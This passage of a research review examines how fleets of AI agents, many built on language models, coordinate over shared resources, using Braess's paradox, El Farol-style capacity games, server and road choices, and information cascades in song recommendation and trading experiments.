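| Payoffs and everyone's routes | 4.74 | 10.88 |
| Payoffs and own routes only | 8.25 | 15.90 |
| Regret and everyone's routes | 9.90 | 17.36 |
| Regret and own routes only | 17.52 | 17.71 |

The model, the network and the incentives were the same in all eight cases, but the share of agents using the bridge ranged from about a quarter to nearly all. Agents given a summary of their own regret came closest to the equilibrium, so they paid almost the full 360 each. They came closer than two standard learning algorithms, which put about 14 of 18 agents on the bridge under the same conditions.

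The human average of 14.82 falls within this range, but that doesn't show that GPT-4o is a good stand-in for people. Rapoport's participants learned their payoffs and everyone's routes after each round. Agents with the same information used the bridge much less, averaging 10.88 with a summary and 4.74 with a transcript.

Agents can coordinate poorly even when few of them cross the bridge. If five agents cross and the other 13 split as evenly as possible between the old routes, the average cost is about 299. If all 13 choose the same old route, it is about 346.

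Agents did crowd in this way on the network without a bridge. When they had full transcripts, the emptier of the two routes carried only about 15% of them on average, or roughly three out of 18, and the crowd moved from one route to the other. With 15 agents on one route and three on the other, the average cost is 340, compared with 300 for an even split. When agents had summaries, the emptier route carried about 40%, or roughly seven out of 18. The average cost of an 11 to seven split is about 304.

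Groups with summaries still swung between routes at the start. In one example from Goodyear and colleagues, 13 agents took the lower route in the first round, 17 took the upper route in the second, and 14 took the lower route in the third. But the groups with summaries moved closer to an even split as the rounds went on, while most groups with transcripts showed no clear trend.

The agents' written reasoning suggests how the swings arose. One agent with a transcript noticed that the upper route had been crowded, predicted that many drivers would switch to the lower one, and then switched to the lower one itself. Goodyear and colleagues also found that agents with transcripts often considered only the most recent round. These observations come from a small number of outputs, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its choice.

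The agents' similarity explains the swings better than self-interest does, since all 18 saw similar records and made the same mistake. Self-interest is a weak explanation because an agent that stayed put while the others moved would have saved a lot. But Goodyear and colleagues did not test a mixture of models, so a mixed group might have swung too.

For a fleet that swings like this, the bridge might not be harmful. The agents were already wasting about 40 per trip without it, and if a few take the bridge, the average agent may do better than before. Braess's prediction that the new link makes everyone worse off assumes that agents were using the old network well.

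### Feedback is an environment change too

Agents did worse together when they had better information about their own choices, because regret measures what one agent could have gained by acting alone.

When the agents are split evenly between the old routes and the bridge is empty, any one of them could have saved 110 by crossing, so every agent's record shows a regret of 110. In later rounds, an agent on the bridge always sees a regret of zero, because no other route would have been better, while an agent on an old route always sees a regret of at least 30. These figures are accurate, and they all favor the bridge. But the saving of 110 was available to only one agent, and once all 18 cross, each is 60 worse off than at the start.

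A record of regret is therefore a one-agent test that every agent runs after every round, with the same flaw as an operator's.

Learning about an existing link can do the same harm as adding one, and *On Information Controls* (2026) applies this idea to Braess's bridge. In the experiment with GPT-4o, the agents knew every route and every cost from the start, and changing how they saw past results was enough to move most of them onto the bridge. An operator could do this without thinking of it as a change to the fleet's environment, for example by shortening the agents' logs to save money.

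Whether summaries help depends on the network. When there were two equally good routes, summaries reduced the swings between them, which raised the agents' payoffs. On the network with the bridge, they generally lowered payoffs, because they helped each agent find the route that was best for itself. So a format that tests well on one task may do badly on another, even with the same fleet.

Feedback matters for people as well. In the experiment by Gisches and Rapoport, half the groups saw everyone's choices and payoffs after each round. Members of the other groups saw only their own payoff and how many people had taken their route. On the network with the added links, people with less information earned 11.3% more, partly because they were slower to settle on those links. They also earned 2.8% more on the network without the links. By the last ten rounds with the added links, both kinds of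 group earned almost the same, so withholding information had mainly delayed the harm.

Giving people information during a journey can have a similar effect. In *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox*, groups of 12 people chose routes on a network where theory predicted that live information would raise total travel costs. Total costs rose significantly in 11 of 12 groups.

No simple rule about how much to show agents fits all these results. Seeing everyone's choices brought people to the equilibrium sooner but tended to keep GPT-4o agents away from it. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), agents set prices for competing firms. Those that saw rivals' prices and had summaries of past prices converged on the competitive equilibrium, while agents in some other set-ups kept prices close to monopoly levels. Summaries were therefore associated with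 reaching equilibrium in both experiments with AI agents, but the competitive equilibrium is the better outcome for customers, unlike the equilibrium after a route is added.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

Agents that know nothing about the network except their own travel times can do better than the equilibrium. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, simulated 100 such agents on a version of Braess's network where the average travel time is 1.5 at the joint optimum and 2 at equilibrium. Each agent keeps an estimate of the travel time on each of three routes. It normally takes the route with the lowest estimate, and 1% of the time it picks one at random. After a trip that takes time t, it updates its estimate Q for that route:

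new Q = Q + α(t − Q).

The learning rate, α, determines how much the latest trip changes an agent's estimate of travel time. If an agent expects a trip to take 1.5 and it takes 2, the new estimate is 1.8 with a learning rate of 0.6, but only 1.505 with a rate of 0.01.

These agents did not settle. Average travel time rose slowly towards the equilibrium, dropped suddenly towards the optimum, then rose slowly again. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax attribute the cycles to out-of-date estimates. Suppose all the agents are using the bridge and every trip takes 2. An agent may still have an estimate of 1.6 for an old route, from when fewer agents were using the bridge. When its estimate for the bridge rises above 1.6, it goes back to the old route. If many agents switch at about the same time, congestion falls and everyone's trips get faster. Then some agents try the bridge at random and find it quick,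 and traffic gradually returns to it.

The average over a whole cycle was better than the equilibrium, and it was best with learning rates between about 0.6 and 0.8. Agents that learned slowly spent long periods close to the equilibrium.

More feedback removed this benefit. When agents also learned the current travel times on the routes they had not taken, and updated all three estimates equally fast, the cycles disappeared and the agents stayed near the equilibrium. Yet any one agent did better by using this feedback. So here too, a trial on one agent would show a clear improvement, but giving the feedback to the whole fleet would make every agent's journey longer.

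The learning rate causes a similar conflict. If all the other agents use a rate of 0.6, a single agent does better with a rate of about 0.01, because its estimates then average out the fluctuations that the others cause. If the others learn slowly, a single agent does better by learning quickly. No shared setting is an equilibrium, so agents with separate designers would end up with different settings and lose most or all of the benefit.

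A company that sets the learning rate for every agent could keep them all at the good setting. This supports the view that identical agents are easier to coordinate, although the benefit here comes from stale information rather than a common objective. The benefit was also observed over 100,000 rounds, with agents far simpler than a language model.

AI agents that learn at the same time can fail to find the best routes even when no harmful link has been added. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) simulated 22 commuters choosing between two routes. When one self-driving car replaced a human driver, it quickly learned the best route with every algorithm tested. When ten cars learned at once, they kept changing the traffic that the others were trying to learn about, and only two of seven algorithms found the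 best routes within 8,000 simulated days. With some algorithms, four cars were enough to cause this problem.

### Unequal effects of a new link

An average can hide that some agents gain at the expense of others. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) simulates a Braess network with two starting points and 100 learning agents at each. Adding a link raises the total cost at equilibrium from 300 to 400.

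When all 200 agents learned at the same rate, the total settled between these two figures, and agents from both starting points had similar travel times on average. The researchers then let agents from one starting point learn up to five times as fast as the others. The total hardly changed, but the fast learners had persistently shorter travel times than the slow ones. This gap appeared only after the new link opened and was largest when the learning rates differed most.

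Michailidis and colleagues also modelled part of the Amsterdam metro, with one group of passengers starting in the west and another in the east. In the model, the North–South line, which opened in 2018, lowers passengers' total cost at equilibrium from 9,700 to 7,349, and a hypothetical line from the west to Amstel station lowers it to 6,648. At each stage the equilibrium is also the joint optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1 and an operator might expect no trouble.

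Unequal learning rates still caused problems. After the North–South line opened, the passengers as a whole eventually reached the lowest total travel time, but if those from the east learned faster, those from the west ended up with longer journeys than they would have at equilibrium. After the second new line opened, some combinations of learning rates kept total travel time permanently above the optimum.

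These passengers are also simple learners, and the metro model includes only a few stations. But a fleet that serves several customers could have the same kind of inequality. Some customers may let their agents try a new tool at once, while others wait for approval, and the first group can benefit at the expense of the second. An operator who tracked only the fleet's average would miss this.

### Results from newer models

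GPT-4o is much weaker than the models that companies use for agents in late 2026, so the numbers in the table do not reliably predict how a current fleet would behave. Goodyear and colleagues called for tests on models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which were too expensive to run in such numbers at the time.

Later studies have mostly used other games. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tested agents that share network resources or act as competing firms. Ezaki and colleagues had newer models choose between two servers, and used two identical roads in another experiment. None of these games has a link that, like Braess's bridge, is always best for the individual.

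The most relevant theory comes from *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026). It proves that agents which predict others' behaviour from past rounds, and respond well to their predictions, eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. The paper also tested agents in five repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. As the title suggests, it treats failure to reach an equilibrium as the problem. On Braess's network the equilibrium is the problem, so agents that reason better might reach the worse outcome sooner. (Agents that plan many rounds ahead could in theory sustain something better by threatening to retaliate, but the 18-person groups never did.)

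In two studies of simulated commuters, the outcome depended heavily on the set-up. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), 40 agents chose between two routes. All 40 took the first route on day one, but by day six they had settled into a stable split of 15 and 25, with equal travel times. They did not swing back and forth like the GPT-4o agents with transcripts. The researchers had designed them to be reluctant to change routes, so only some moved each day. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) added a third road to a network with tolls. The travellers' choices were similar to the equilibrium prediction when the new road was a good alternative, but not when it was worse than the existing roads.

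It is also unclear whether the best format for GPT-4o would be the best for another model. In the server experiment, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 behaved very differently when given the same information. A stronger model might avoid predicting where the crowd will go and then joining it, which would reduce the swings on two equal routes. The same skill would also make it easier to see that crossing the bridge is always better for an individual agent.

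An agent could instead reason that its copies will probably choose as it does. One GPT-4o agent came close when it considered the congestion that would result "if everyone thinks similarly", and it took the bridge. But this reasoning alone does not give agents a reason to avoid the bridge. If all 18 are certain to take the same route, the bridge costs each of them 360 and either old route costs 390. They can do better only by taking different routes from one another. If each tossed a coin to choose between the two old routes, the average cost would be about 305, almost as low as before the bridge existed.

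## Can identical agents share scarce capacity without communicating?

Agents can spread over two routes without a plan if each tosses a coin to choose. Agents built on language models tend to predict what the others will do, and if they all make the same prediction, they may all choose the same route.

### The El Farol problem

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who decide each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is pleasant only if fewer than 60 of them come. They can't consult one another and know only the attendance in past weeks. Each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 people to come.

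If all 100 people use the same attendance forecast, they all go when it is below 60 and none go when it is above 60, so the forecast is always wrong by more than 40. More data would not help, because people make the forecast wrong by acting on it.

Arthur's simulated people did better because they used different rules. He wrote several dozen simple ones, such as expecting the same attendance as last week, and gave each person a random handful. Each person acted on whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept fluctuating, but it averaged 60. If most of the rules in use predicted a crowd for a while, few people came, and the rules that predicted low attendance proved accurate.

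Arthur left readers to ponder what would happen if everyone had the same set of rules. They would all act on the same rule each week, so the bar would be either packed or empty. (Average attendance could still be 60, if everyone went three weeks in five.)

Physicists later studied a simpler version, the minority game, in which an odd number of agents choose between two options and those on the less popular side win. *Shedding light on El Farol* showed that results about this game carry over to Arthur's problem. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) states that agents with identical prediction strategies would either fall into repeating cycles or use the capacity poorly.

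Identical language models can crowd onto the same road without communicating. In the two-road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, some groups of 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini received no traffic report, only their own recent travel times. In one group, 29 agents were on one road and 21 on the other. All 29 on the slower road switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, so 48 ended up on the same road. From then on, nearly all the agents switched roads every day. Trips in these groups took 96 minutes on average, compared with 60.8 if each agent had chosen by coin toss.

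Other groups received both the tip about the emptier road and the warning about the crowd. As in the smaller groups, nearly all the agents took the other road, even though any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. None of the ten groups broke this pattern within 100 rounds. Two other model families also avoided the recommended road more after the warning, but they did not get stuck on one road. Groups of twenty people who received the same warning stayed close to an even split.

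### Seven agents and two places

A small example shows what identical agents can achieve with randomness alone. Seven agents share a resource with two places, and each round every agent decides whether to ask for one. If each asks independently with probability 2/7, the average demand is exactly two. The chance that more than two ask is

1 − (5/7)⁷ − 7(2/7)(5/7)⁶ − 21(2/7)²(5/7)⁵ ≈ 0.32.

If all seven agents make the same choice in each round, still seeking a place with probability 2/7, demand exceeds capacity in 29% of rounds. That is slightly less often than when they choose independently, but the excess is five places every time. In all the other rounds, both places are empty.

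| How the agents decide | Rounds over capacity | Average excess in those rounds | Rounds with both places empty | Places used per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 32% | 1.4 | 9% | 1.54 |
| All as one | 29% | 5 | 71% | 0.57 |
| In turns, two at a time | 0% | – | 0% | 2 |

The last column assumes that the resource still serves two agents when more than two ask. If an overload blocks everyone, independent agents use 0.90 places per round, and agents that all make the same choice use none.

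The frequency of overload is therefore misleading by itself, because agents can also lower it by asking less often. If each asks with probability 1/7, demand exceeds capacity in about 7% of rounds, but more than half the capacity goes unused.

Correlation between agents can make overload more or less likely, depending on how many agents share the places. Mori and Johnson (2026) argue in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* that it makes overload more likely, which is true in the cases they tested. With four agents and two places, for example, the overload rate rises from 31% to 50% when all the agents make the same choice. With seven agents and two places, however, correlation makes overloads slightly rarer but much larger.

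### Do smarter agents overload the resource more?

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, the physicist Neil Johnson had seven agents compete for between one and six places. They ran on small, old language models such as GPT-2, which could fit inside a car or a medical device. From the number of requests in recent rounds, each agent's model estimated how many there would be in the next. Outside code, which knew the capacity, converted this into q, the probability that demand would fit. Each agent also had a disposition d between 0 and 1, and it asked for a place with probability

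dq + (1 − d)(1 − q).

Johnson compared five levels of agent sophistication. An agent with d = 1 followed its forecast, and one with d = 0 did the opposite. Agents gained a point if they asked for capacity when total demand fit within it, or held back when it didn't. Otherwise they lost a point.

| Level | Agents | Source of the results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coin flips weighted to match capacity | Calculation |
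| 2 | One model, with learning | Calculation |
| 3 | Different models, no learning | Simulation |
| 4 | Different models, with learning | Simulation |
| 5 | As level 4, but agents also form groups | Simulation |

"Learning" here means that agents adjust their dispositions while the language models stay the same. Johnson ran each simulation for 500 rounds with each of 20 random seeds.

With one to three places, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 the most, because identical agents that learned could herd together. Levels 4 and 5 did best with four or more places. The best-performing levels changed when capacity was about half the population, and this was also true in tests with 11 and 15 agents. Forming groups helped only when places were scarce. With 15 agents, it lowered the overload rate by about 12 percentage points with six places but raised it by about 9 points with ten.

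Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars "should run identical cheap firmware" if it has two charging stations, but should invest in diverse models that learn if it has five.

The first half of this advice has less support than it seems to have. The agents at level 1 weren't language models. Each was a weighted coin flip with probability C/N, where C is the number of places and N the number of agents, so whoever set the probability had to know both numbers. A city that knows it has seven cars and two chargers could also assign the cars turns. The level 1 result supports using well-calibrated randomness, but it is little evidence for using cheap or identical models. The agents at level 2 were also identical, and they did worst.

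The changeover at half the population may also come largely from how Johnson set up the agents. At levels 4 and 5 their dispositions started evenly spread from 0 to 1, with an average of one half. If such agents share a forecast, the formula gives an average of 3.5 requests a round whatever the forecast and whatever the capacity. Seven fair coins would do the same, and comparing them with coins weighted to C/N gives a similar pattern:

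| Places | Rounds over capacity, weighted coins | Rounds over capacity, fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

Agents that decide by flipping a fair coin do comparatively worse with up to three places and better with four or more, as levels 4 and 5 did. With a single place, level 5 agents overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds, close to the 94% for coin-flipping agents. So the low overload of diverse, learning agents when capacity is plentiful may mostly reflect low demand. Johnson reports that at level 5 only three or four agents asked on average, even when there was room for more.

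He also reports that some agents did very well while the group failed. With one place, level 5 agents that followed their forecasts "won" 84% of rounds. But an agent can win an overloaded round only by not asking, so these agents must have won at least three-quarters of all rounds that way, which would not be a success for an owner whose car needed charging.

### Larger models that know the limit

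Mori and Johnson tested larger models in groups of three or four and told them the capacity and the number of agents. With four agents and two places, models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, overloaded it in 53.8%. Agents that decided by independent coin flips would overload it in 31.25%.

This is some evidence that knowing the limit is not enough. It is weaker evidence that larger models are worse, because the 43 runs also differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in how much randomness the researchers added. Mori and Johnson also warn about this.

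The rate of overload depended heavily on the personality the prompt gave the agents. With three agents and one place, it was 25% when the prompt told every agent to be cautious, 81% when it told them all to expect patterns to repeat, and 89% when it told them all to be optimistic. Mori and Johnson suspect that the agents asked at the same time because they reasoned similarly, but their measurements suggest that the optimists simply asked too often. In all three groups, the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round. The optimists asked in about 90% of rounds, and at that rate three fully independent agents would exceed one place 97% of the time, so making their choices less correlated would not have fixed the problem.

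The cautious agents had a low overload rate, but an operator who watched only for overloads would have missed that some of them went long periods without the resource. Across all the runs, one type of agent, which cautious prompts often produced, asked for the resource in only 20% of rounds. The longest spell without it averaged 73.5 rounds for these agents, and three of them got nothing in 100 rounds.

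### Rewarding copies for being different

Sharing scarce capacity requires coordinated divergence, meaning that agents succeed only by choosing differently from one another. Ballestero and colleagues tested this in their naming experiment by offering rewards for giving either the same answer as another participant or a different one.

With no reward for matching or differing, two copies of a model matched 58% of the time and two people 14%. Rewarding matching raised these rates to 72% and 31%, while rewarding differing lowered them to 27% and 3.5%. The models responded to the incentive, but copies rewarded for differing still matched nearly eight times as often as people. At those rates, a group of seven, which has 21 pairs, would average 5.7 matching pairs among copies and 0.7 among people.

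The models usually understood the task, and their written reasoning included plans to choose something obscure. But copies that look for an obscure answer in the same way may well find the same one. Reasoning models avoided matching more often than other models. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched 11% of the time, while copies of Gemma 3 27B matched 93% of the time, about as often as when they were rewarded for matching.

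Ballestero and colleagues then tried to make the answers more varied. In one test, they had each model list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random.

| Who answered | How often two answers matched |
|---|---|
| Copies of one model, rewarded for differing | 27% |
| Two different models, rewarded for differing | 9% |
| Copies of one model, picking at random from a list | 12% |
| Two different models, picking at random from a list | 4% |
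| People, rewarded for differing | 3.5% |

Using a mix of models removed more than half the collisions, and so did asking for a random pick. Doing both brought the models close to the human level. Their picks were still not truly random. Two truly random picks from the same 100 answers would match 1% of the time, although some questions, such as naming a month, have far fewer answers.

Temperature made less difference. Copies matched more often at the lowest setting and less often at the highest, though the decrease was not statistically significant. Telling models that they faced an exact copy had little effect on average, but it substantially helped those that don't reason at length.

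In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told thirteen models that the other players were copies of them. The models played one-round games without communicating. A score of 0 matches the worst symmetric equilibrium, and 1 matches the best joint outcome. In two-player games that rewarded players for choosing differently, several open-weight models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86.

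Copies that get exactly the same input and choose independently can't score that high. With two equally good options, they choose differently at most half the time, which is a score of 0. Something must have distinguished the copies. Most likely, the researchers queried them as Player 1 and Player 2, which gave each copy a role.

The skill did not extend reliably to teams. In games between teams of two or three agents, most open-weight models scored below the equilibrium when the agents shared a congestible resource. With three options instead of two, even the best models lost most of their advantage. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two frontier models out of the team games because of cost.

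### A random number or a role

*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) states that identical agents with the same observations and no randomness all do the same thing, so they can't get the best payoff in a task that requires different actions. Agents could instead act one after another, each seeing the earlier choices, but the number of steps then grows with the size of the team.

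The server experiments by Ezaki and colleagues show how much identical agents can gain by choosing at random. In one version, nine copies had one round left to choose between two servers, one that could finish six jobs and one that could finish two. If each copy independently chose the larger server with the best possible probability, about 74%, they would finish 7.40 jobs on average, compared with six if they all chose the larger server.

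After being told that the larger server was working again, nearly all copies of four of the five models chose it. These models included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which both reasoned before answering. Copies of the fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, chose the smaller server too often and finished 4.88 jobs. Copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 all still chose the larger server when told that nine agents were competing.

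Copies of GPT-6.1 Sol finished more jobs when each had a different number, and they seem to have invented a threshold for choosing a server. In one test with random numbers between 0 and 1, two-thirds of the copies with numbers above 0.7 chose the smaller server, and none of the copies with lower numbers did.

Claude Haiku 5.5 needed an explicit rule. When Ezaki and colleagues told agents with numbers below 0.22 to use the smaller server and left the others free to choose, Haiku's copies finished 7.33 jobs instead of 6.00. But the same rule lowered GPT-6 Luna's result from 6.25 to 5.25, because more than half of the other agents also chose the smaller server. When the rule specified a server for every agent, copies of Haiku and Sol followed it exactly and finished 7.46 jobs.

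These results fall short of eight because a random draw does not always send the right number of agents to each server. If the agents have fixed roles, with agents one to seven using the larger server and agents eight and nine using the smaller, they finish all eight jobs that the servers can handle and don't need to exchange messages when they choose.

But a role helps only if it determines what the agent does. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports that identical agents acting at the same time failed to split up across targets when they needed to, even with a public role or with random sampling of their outputs.

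### When diversity helps

Some fleets need neither randomness nor roles. When Ezaki and colleagues reduced the nine jobs to six, or allowed a second round, copies of Haiku still all chose the larger server and lost nothing. An operator can check this in advance. If n jobs have h rounds left, and two servers finish a and b jobs per round, sending everyone to the first server wastes

min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

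jobs. With nine jobs, one round and capacities of six and two, that is two jobs. With two rounds it is zero.

If capacity is short and one company runs the whole fleet, fixed roles are the best choice as long as the number of agents and the capacity are known and stable. If agents come and go, the places of absent agents stand empty, and independent random choices may work better. Ordinary software should make the random draw, because language models do it badly. Mori and Johnson suggest having the model set the probability of asking and leaving the draw to a separate program. (Engineers do something similar when they add random delays to retries.)

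Random choice can also work among agents with different owners. In the server example, if each agent knew the capacities and pursued only its own interest, then in equilibrium each would choose the larger server 81% of the time. Together they would finish 7.29 jobs on average, slightly below the maximum of 7.40 for agents choosing independently. The loss is small because an agent that expects one server to be crowded does better by choosing the other.

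Using a mix of models helps most when nobody can assign roles to the agents or make them randomise, as when many customers bring their own assistants to one service. It made collisions much rarer in the naming tasks. It does not help if all the agents send requests too often, and different models can still favour the same server.

The benefits of diversity may also be uneven. Ezaki and colleagues put people and AI agents on the same two roads, and the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. This made the group's average travel time lower than it was with agents alone. But in groups of fifteen agents and five people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44.

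## Do AI agents copy one another when they can see one another's choices?

Agents that make the same forecast can crowd onto one road without seeing one another's choices. If they can see those choices, they may also copy them, even when each agent has some evidence of its own.

### How an information cascade starts

Suppose a thousand agents choose in turn between tools A and B, one of which is better. Each agent runs a private test that identifies the better tool 70% of the time. It also sees the earlier agents' choices, but not their test results.

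The first agent follows its test. If the second agent's test disagrees with the first agent's choice, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we assume that the second agent follows its own test too. If both agents choose A, the third can infer that both their tests favoured A. If the third agent's own test favours B, it cancels out one of those two tests. That leaves a 70% chance that A is better, so the third agent chooses A.

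It would have chosen A whatever its own test showed, so its choice tells the fourth agent nothing. The fourth agent is in the same position as the third, and so is every agent after it. Economists call this an information cascade. Banerjee described it in 1992, as did Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. (The selling cascades in market crashes can happen without any such reasoning.)

In this example, a cascade starts as soon as one tool leads by two choices, which takes between three and four agents on average. The chance that it favours the worse tool is 0.3²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or about 16%. The average agent therefore picks the better tool more often than the 70% of the time it would alone, but there is now about a 16% chance that nearly all the thousand agents pick the worse one, whereas about 300 would pick it every time if they couldn't see one another's choices.

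A trial in which only one agent could see the others' choices would exaggerate the benefit, because that agent would have 999 independent opinions to go on and would almost always be right.

### Thirteen models and 48 songs

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested copying on a large scale by adapting Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose which unfamiliar songs to download. Each AI agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. The agents acted one after another, and each had a persona with an age, a country and favourite genres.

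The researchers ran 17 separate worlds for each of 13 models. In one world, 1,440 agents chose without knowing what others had recommended. In eight worlds, 720 agents each saw how many recommendations every song had so far. In the other eight, the list also put the most recommended songs first. All 17 worlds for a given model used the same songs and started with no recommendations, so if different songs won in different worlds, the songs' quality could not be the reason.

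For every model, the winning songs varied more between worlds when agents could see the counts. For the worlds with ordered lists, the table shows how strongly songs' popularity correlated with the first 30 agents' choices and with the choices agents made independently.

| Who chose | Correlation with the first 30 choosers | Correlation with independent choices |
|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.72 | 0.56 |
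| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 | 0.12 |

Early and late choices would partly match even without copying, because the same songs appeal to both groups. The gap between the two columns is therefore a better indicator of copying than the first column alone. The gap is small for GPT-5. For Gemma 3 4B, the first 30 agents' choices almost entirely determined the later ones.

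People tended to correct their early mistakes. In 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds with visible counts, later downloads were closer to people's independent tastes than earlier ones. The AI groups showed no consistent change, though they might have corrected themselves in a longer run.

More capable models herded less. With ordered lists, the correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and how far the counts shifted its choices from those it made independently was −0.85. With counts alone, it was −0.55, which narrowly missed statistical significance. But the more capable models were not reliably better at correcting a cascade once it had started.

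*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for model size, in chains of agents that assess applications. Small models agreed with one another about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. Models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. The large models may have agreed partly because they reached the same answer independently, but that doesn't explain as well why they corrected so few errors. Size is only a rough guide to capability, so this result may not conflict with the earlier one.

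### Models that ignore the crowd

Models copied much less in a trading experiment. In the US Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated Cipriani and Guarino's study of 32 finance professionals, replacing the professionals with four models from 2024 and 2025. Traders take turns to buy or sell an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each sees the earlier trades and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time.

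In one version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so there is nothing to gain by copying them. The models followed their own signals in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In another version, the price adjusts too slowly, so copying earlier trades is sometimes the best choice. The models followed their own signals 97% of the time in that version, compared with 51% for the professionals.

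The models never joined the crowd against their own signals in either version, and the professionals rarely did. They herded in only about 5% or 6% of decisions, according to a later version of the paper (Hansen and Lee, 2026), so most of the gap had other causes, such as professionals choosing not to trade.

The models' independence was also partly a mistake. In one round, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that a bad signal made the asset worth 30, which would have been correct with no earlier trades. With those trades taken into account, the asset was worth 83 on average, so the agent should have bought it.

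Hansen and Lee also tried a version with a fixed price, which makes the decision equivalent to choosing between tools A and B. The models followed their own signals more than 99% of the time, even when one option led by two or more earlier choices. A fleet of such agents would not start a cascade. Each agent would be right only 70% of the time, but the record of their choices would become more informative as it grew.

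Attempts to make agents more profitable may undo this independence. When Hansen and Lee told the models in the prompt when herding was the best choice, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the version with the slow price. The models' average expected profit per decision rose from 3.8 to 15. More capable models might work out when to herd without being told.

How much a model relies on others may also depend on how good its own evidence is. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave nine models a private clue and the opinions of one to three advisers. The ideal weight for each piece of evidence was 1. When clues and advisers were right about 70% of the time, the models underweighted both. When both were right only 55% of the time, the models gave advisers a weight of more than 1.55 and their own clue 0.81.

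At those weights, an agent would follow a single earlier choice against its own evidence, so a cascade could start with the first agent. But the 55% figure appeared only in a legal task, and the more reliable evidence in medical and investment tasks, so the subject matter could explain the difference.

### Songs and markets

The trading agents knew how accurate their private signals were, whereas the song agents had only titles to judge by when they picked which lyrics to read, and there was no correct song to pick. An agent deciding what to recommend could reasonably treat popularity as evidence of what people like.

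Early leads also grew more easily in the song experiment because a song that no agent picked could not gain a recommendation. Herding decreased but did not disappear when each agent could read the lyrics of twelve songs instead of four.

Songs in the experiment did not become less attractive as more people chose them. In a market, each purchase raises the price, which discourages the next one. A tool that slows down under load discourages further use in a similar way, provided agents can see the delay and respond to it sensibly. A list of tools sorted by number of users is more like the song chart. An operator who adds such a list to help agents find good tools may therefore get a fleet whose preferences depend on what the first few agents happened to try.

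### How much agents see of one another's work

Agents that discuss a question can pool what they know or all follow the most prominent agent. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Social Networks of LLM Agents* that the outcome can depend on how widely each agent spreads its attention. In their model, every agent starts with its own estimate of a quantity and repeatedly moves towards a weighted average of the others' estimates. Each source has a score s that rises with how often the agent hears from it and how prominent it is in the group. The source's weight is proportional to s^(1/β), where β is the width of the agent's attention.

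Suppose an agent hears from three sources with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Width β | First source | Second source | Third source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 10 | 35% | 33% | 32% |

In the experiments, each agent saw messages from just enough sources to cover 90% of the weight. With a width of 0.1, this agent would read only the first source, and with a width of 10 it would read all three.

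Liu and colleagues proved that if attention is narrow enough and one source dominates, the effective number of agents is at most eight, no matter how large the group is. Wide attention removes this limit, but the effective number equals the actual number only if every agent hears from the same number of others. For example, if 99 agents each hear only from one central agent, which hears from all of them, the effective number for the group of 100 is about four.

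The researchers tested this on problems where 24 agents each held a different clue and had to combine them, with a confidently wrong agent in the most influential position. Widening the agents' attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points. In a game where 16 agents tried to identify a hidden opponent, the gain was 61 points.

The gains depended on the wrong leader being present. When Liu and colleagues removed it, groups with narrow attention no longer collapsed. The researchers also limited a leader's influence without widening attention, by reducing the weight of any source that received more than its share of the group's attention. After several rounds, this raised accuracy on the clue problems from 10% to 61%, but only from 5% to 18% in the game. Most of these tests used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

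Wider sharing helped because the agents needed to agree on one correct answer. It might not help agents that need to split up between two servers.

### Predicting a group from one agent

An operator could show one agent many possible sets of choices by other agents, record how it responds to each, and calculate what a whole group of such agents would do. This would replace testing one agent while the others stay as they are.

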